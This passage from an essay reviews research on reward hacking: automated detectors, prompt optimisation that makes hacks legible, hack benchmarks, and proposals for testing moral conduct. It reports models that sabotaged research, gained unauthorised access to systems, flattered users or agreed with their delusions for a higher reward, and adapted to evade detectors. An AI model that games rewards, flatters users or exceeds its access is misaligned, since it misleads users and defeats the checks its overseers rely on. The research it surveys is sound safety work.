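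The 2025 model sabotaged research, so the two studies' results differ on how far cheating spreads, perhaps because they trained different models in different ways. Even the narrower result is worrying for moral goals, since many of the worst things people do are also means to a limited end, such as making a sale or meeting a deadline. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) lists a willingness to take harmful actions in pursuit of a narrow task as one of two alignment issues behind incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems. The company presents the August study as early research into how such problems arise, and has not shown that reward hacking in training caused the incidents.

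### Making hacks easier to find

In *Detecting and Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning Systems* (2025), Shihab, Akter and Sharma built six detectors meant to detect hacking automatically while an agent trains. They ran the detectors on 15,247 training episodes from 15 environments, mostly games and simulated robots.

One detector compares the proxy reward with the true reward. If a racing agent normally earns two proxy points for each point of true reward, an episode in which it earns 20 for each point is suspicious. A second detector raises an alarm when the correlation between the two rewards drops sharply. The other four look for anomalies such as impossible scores, strange sequences of actions, sudden jumps in reward and interference with the reward calculation.

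Three experts labelled 2,156 of the episodes by hand. The detectors found 81.7 per cent of the hacks in this sample, and 78.4 per cent of their alarms were correct. In a similar set with 100 hacks, they would catch about 82 and flag about 23 episodes without hacks. Countermeasures based on the framework reduced hacking by up to 54.6 per cent in controlled conditions and lowered performance by 9.1 per cent. Shihab and colleagues expect worse results in practice, partly because agents can adapt to the detectors, which would make the absence of an alarm another proxy.

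The two detectors that compare rewards require somebody to know the true reward, which developers don't know for a moral goal. The other four don't need it, but they work by flagging unusual behaviour. They might catch a chatbot that suddenly began praising every user, but would probably miss one that had been slightly too agreeable since the start of training.

Reinforcement learning stores what a model has learned in billions of parameters that nobody can read. In *Prompt Optimization Makes Reward Hacking Legible*, Biddulph and Carroll (2026) leave the parameters unchanged and instead improve the model's written instructions, called the system prompt. One language model attempts some tasks, and a second reads the attempts and their rewards and rewrites the instructions. If the new version gets a higher reward on the same tasks, it joins a pool of candidates, and the process repeats. The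 final prompt is the candidate with the highest average reward on a separate set of tasks.

They tested this with three deliberately faulty rewards. In one test, a chatbot saw summaries of a user's earlier conversations, which revealed whether the user trusted AI uncritically. It then saw a question about a delusional idea, such as new streetlights watching the user. The reward favoured sensible answers to sceptical users but agreement with trusting ones. In another test, the model had to solve a word puzzle and list possible flaws in its answer. The grader read the list, so reporting flaws honestly could lower the score.

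Optimised instructions that led to frequent hacking usually described the strategy openly. The strategy appeared less consistently in the reasoning of models trained on the same rewards by reinforcement learning. Biddulph and Carroll then had a language model delete the offending instructions. Proxy reward fell, true reward rose and the hacking became less common, with no further training. A developer could also delete the instructions by hand, which would be useful when the reward comes from human preferences that nobody can rewrite.

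This restores some of the appeal of explicit moral requirements, because people can read what the model has learned and object to it. The instructions can also reveal effects of a reward that aren't hacks. In the delusion test, they often told the model to refer users who were already sceptical of an odd idea to mental health professionals. One of the criteria rewarded suggesting that the user talk to a human, and the optimiser had turned this into a routine. A reader can question whether these users need a referral.

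The method has considerable limits. In two of the three settings, no set of instructions earned as much reward as reinforcement learning. In most of the experiments, the second model was explicitly asked to look for hacks. The model that deleted them knew which hack to remove. The optimised instructions may also fail to mention misconduct the model already shows. In an earlier version of the word puzzle, the model rarely criticised its own answers whatever its instructions, so the instructions didn't need to discourage self-criticism.

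### What a moral test would need

All these methods work best when there is a right answer. *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) compared ways of catching hacks in programming tasks and found AI judges highly effective "in unambiguous cases". *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) avoids relying on judges by planting loopholes whose use can be detected automatically. A program has either edited its test file or not, but thoughtful people who read the same reply to a grieving woman may disagree about whether it was caring.

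Shihab and colleagues first had to decide the true objective for each of their test environments. Three researchers and two people from industry proposed objectives, then rated them over three rounds until at least 80 per cent agreed. For the simulated applications, they also played the parts of users, developers and businesses. This method may be good enough for a racing game, but one of the true objectives it produced was a website's conversion rate, the share of visitors who buy something rather than just click. That rate includes purchases that shoppers later regret, and those shoppers would not consider it the true objective.

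Gray Swan already measures some conduct that is closer to moral goals. Gemini 4 Hydrogen scored 17.0 per cent on the sycophancy test and 30.7 per cent on the test for dark patterns, which are designs that manipulate people. These results are useful, but they depend on what Gray Swan counts as manipulation rather than persuasion, just as the cheating rate depends on what it counts as a boundary.

A comparable moral test would first have to separate cases on which nearly everyone agrees from cases on which people reasonably differ. Nearly everyone agrees, for example, that a chatbot shouldn't encourage a recovering addict to take drugs. Testers could give such cases definite answers and count violations the same way as Gray Swan. They would need help from people in the situations described, because a tester who has never been addicted may not recognise encouragement in a reply that seems merely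 sympathetic.

In disputed cases, such as what to tell a man with dementia about his dead wife, a single answer key would only record the testers' own opinion. Testers could instead check whether a model's advice changes for a bad reason, by asking the same question twice and varying only whether the user seems likely to reward agreement. If the model recommends honesty to one user and a comforting lie to the other, its advice probably depends on the expected rating. Testers can establish this without deciding which advice was better, but they still need moral judgement to decide which differences between users should affect the advice. A frightened user, for instance, may need gentler wording than a calm one but should probably hear the same facts.

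A test of this kind would still miss a model that gives everyone the same bad advice. To detect this, researchers would have to follow people for months and ask them, and those close to them, how the advice had turned out. They would need to report results for separate groups as well as the average. Developers would have to keep the findings out of training and out of the choice between versions, because a company that selects models by what a panel of users says after six months has a reason to produce models that please the panel at that point.
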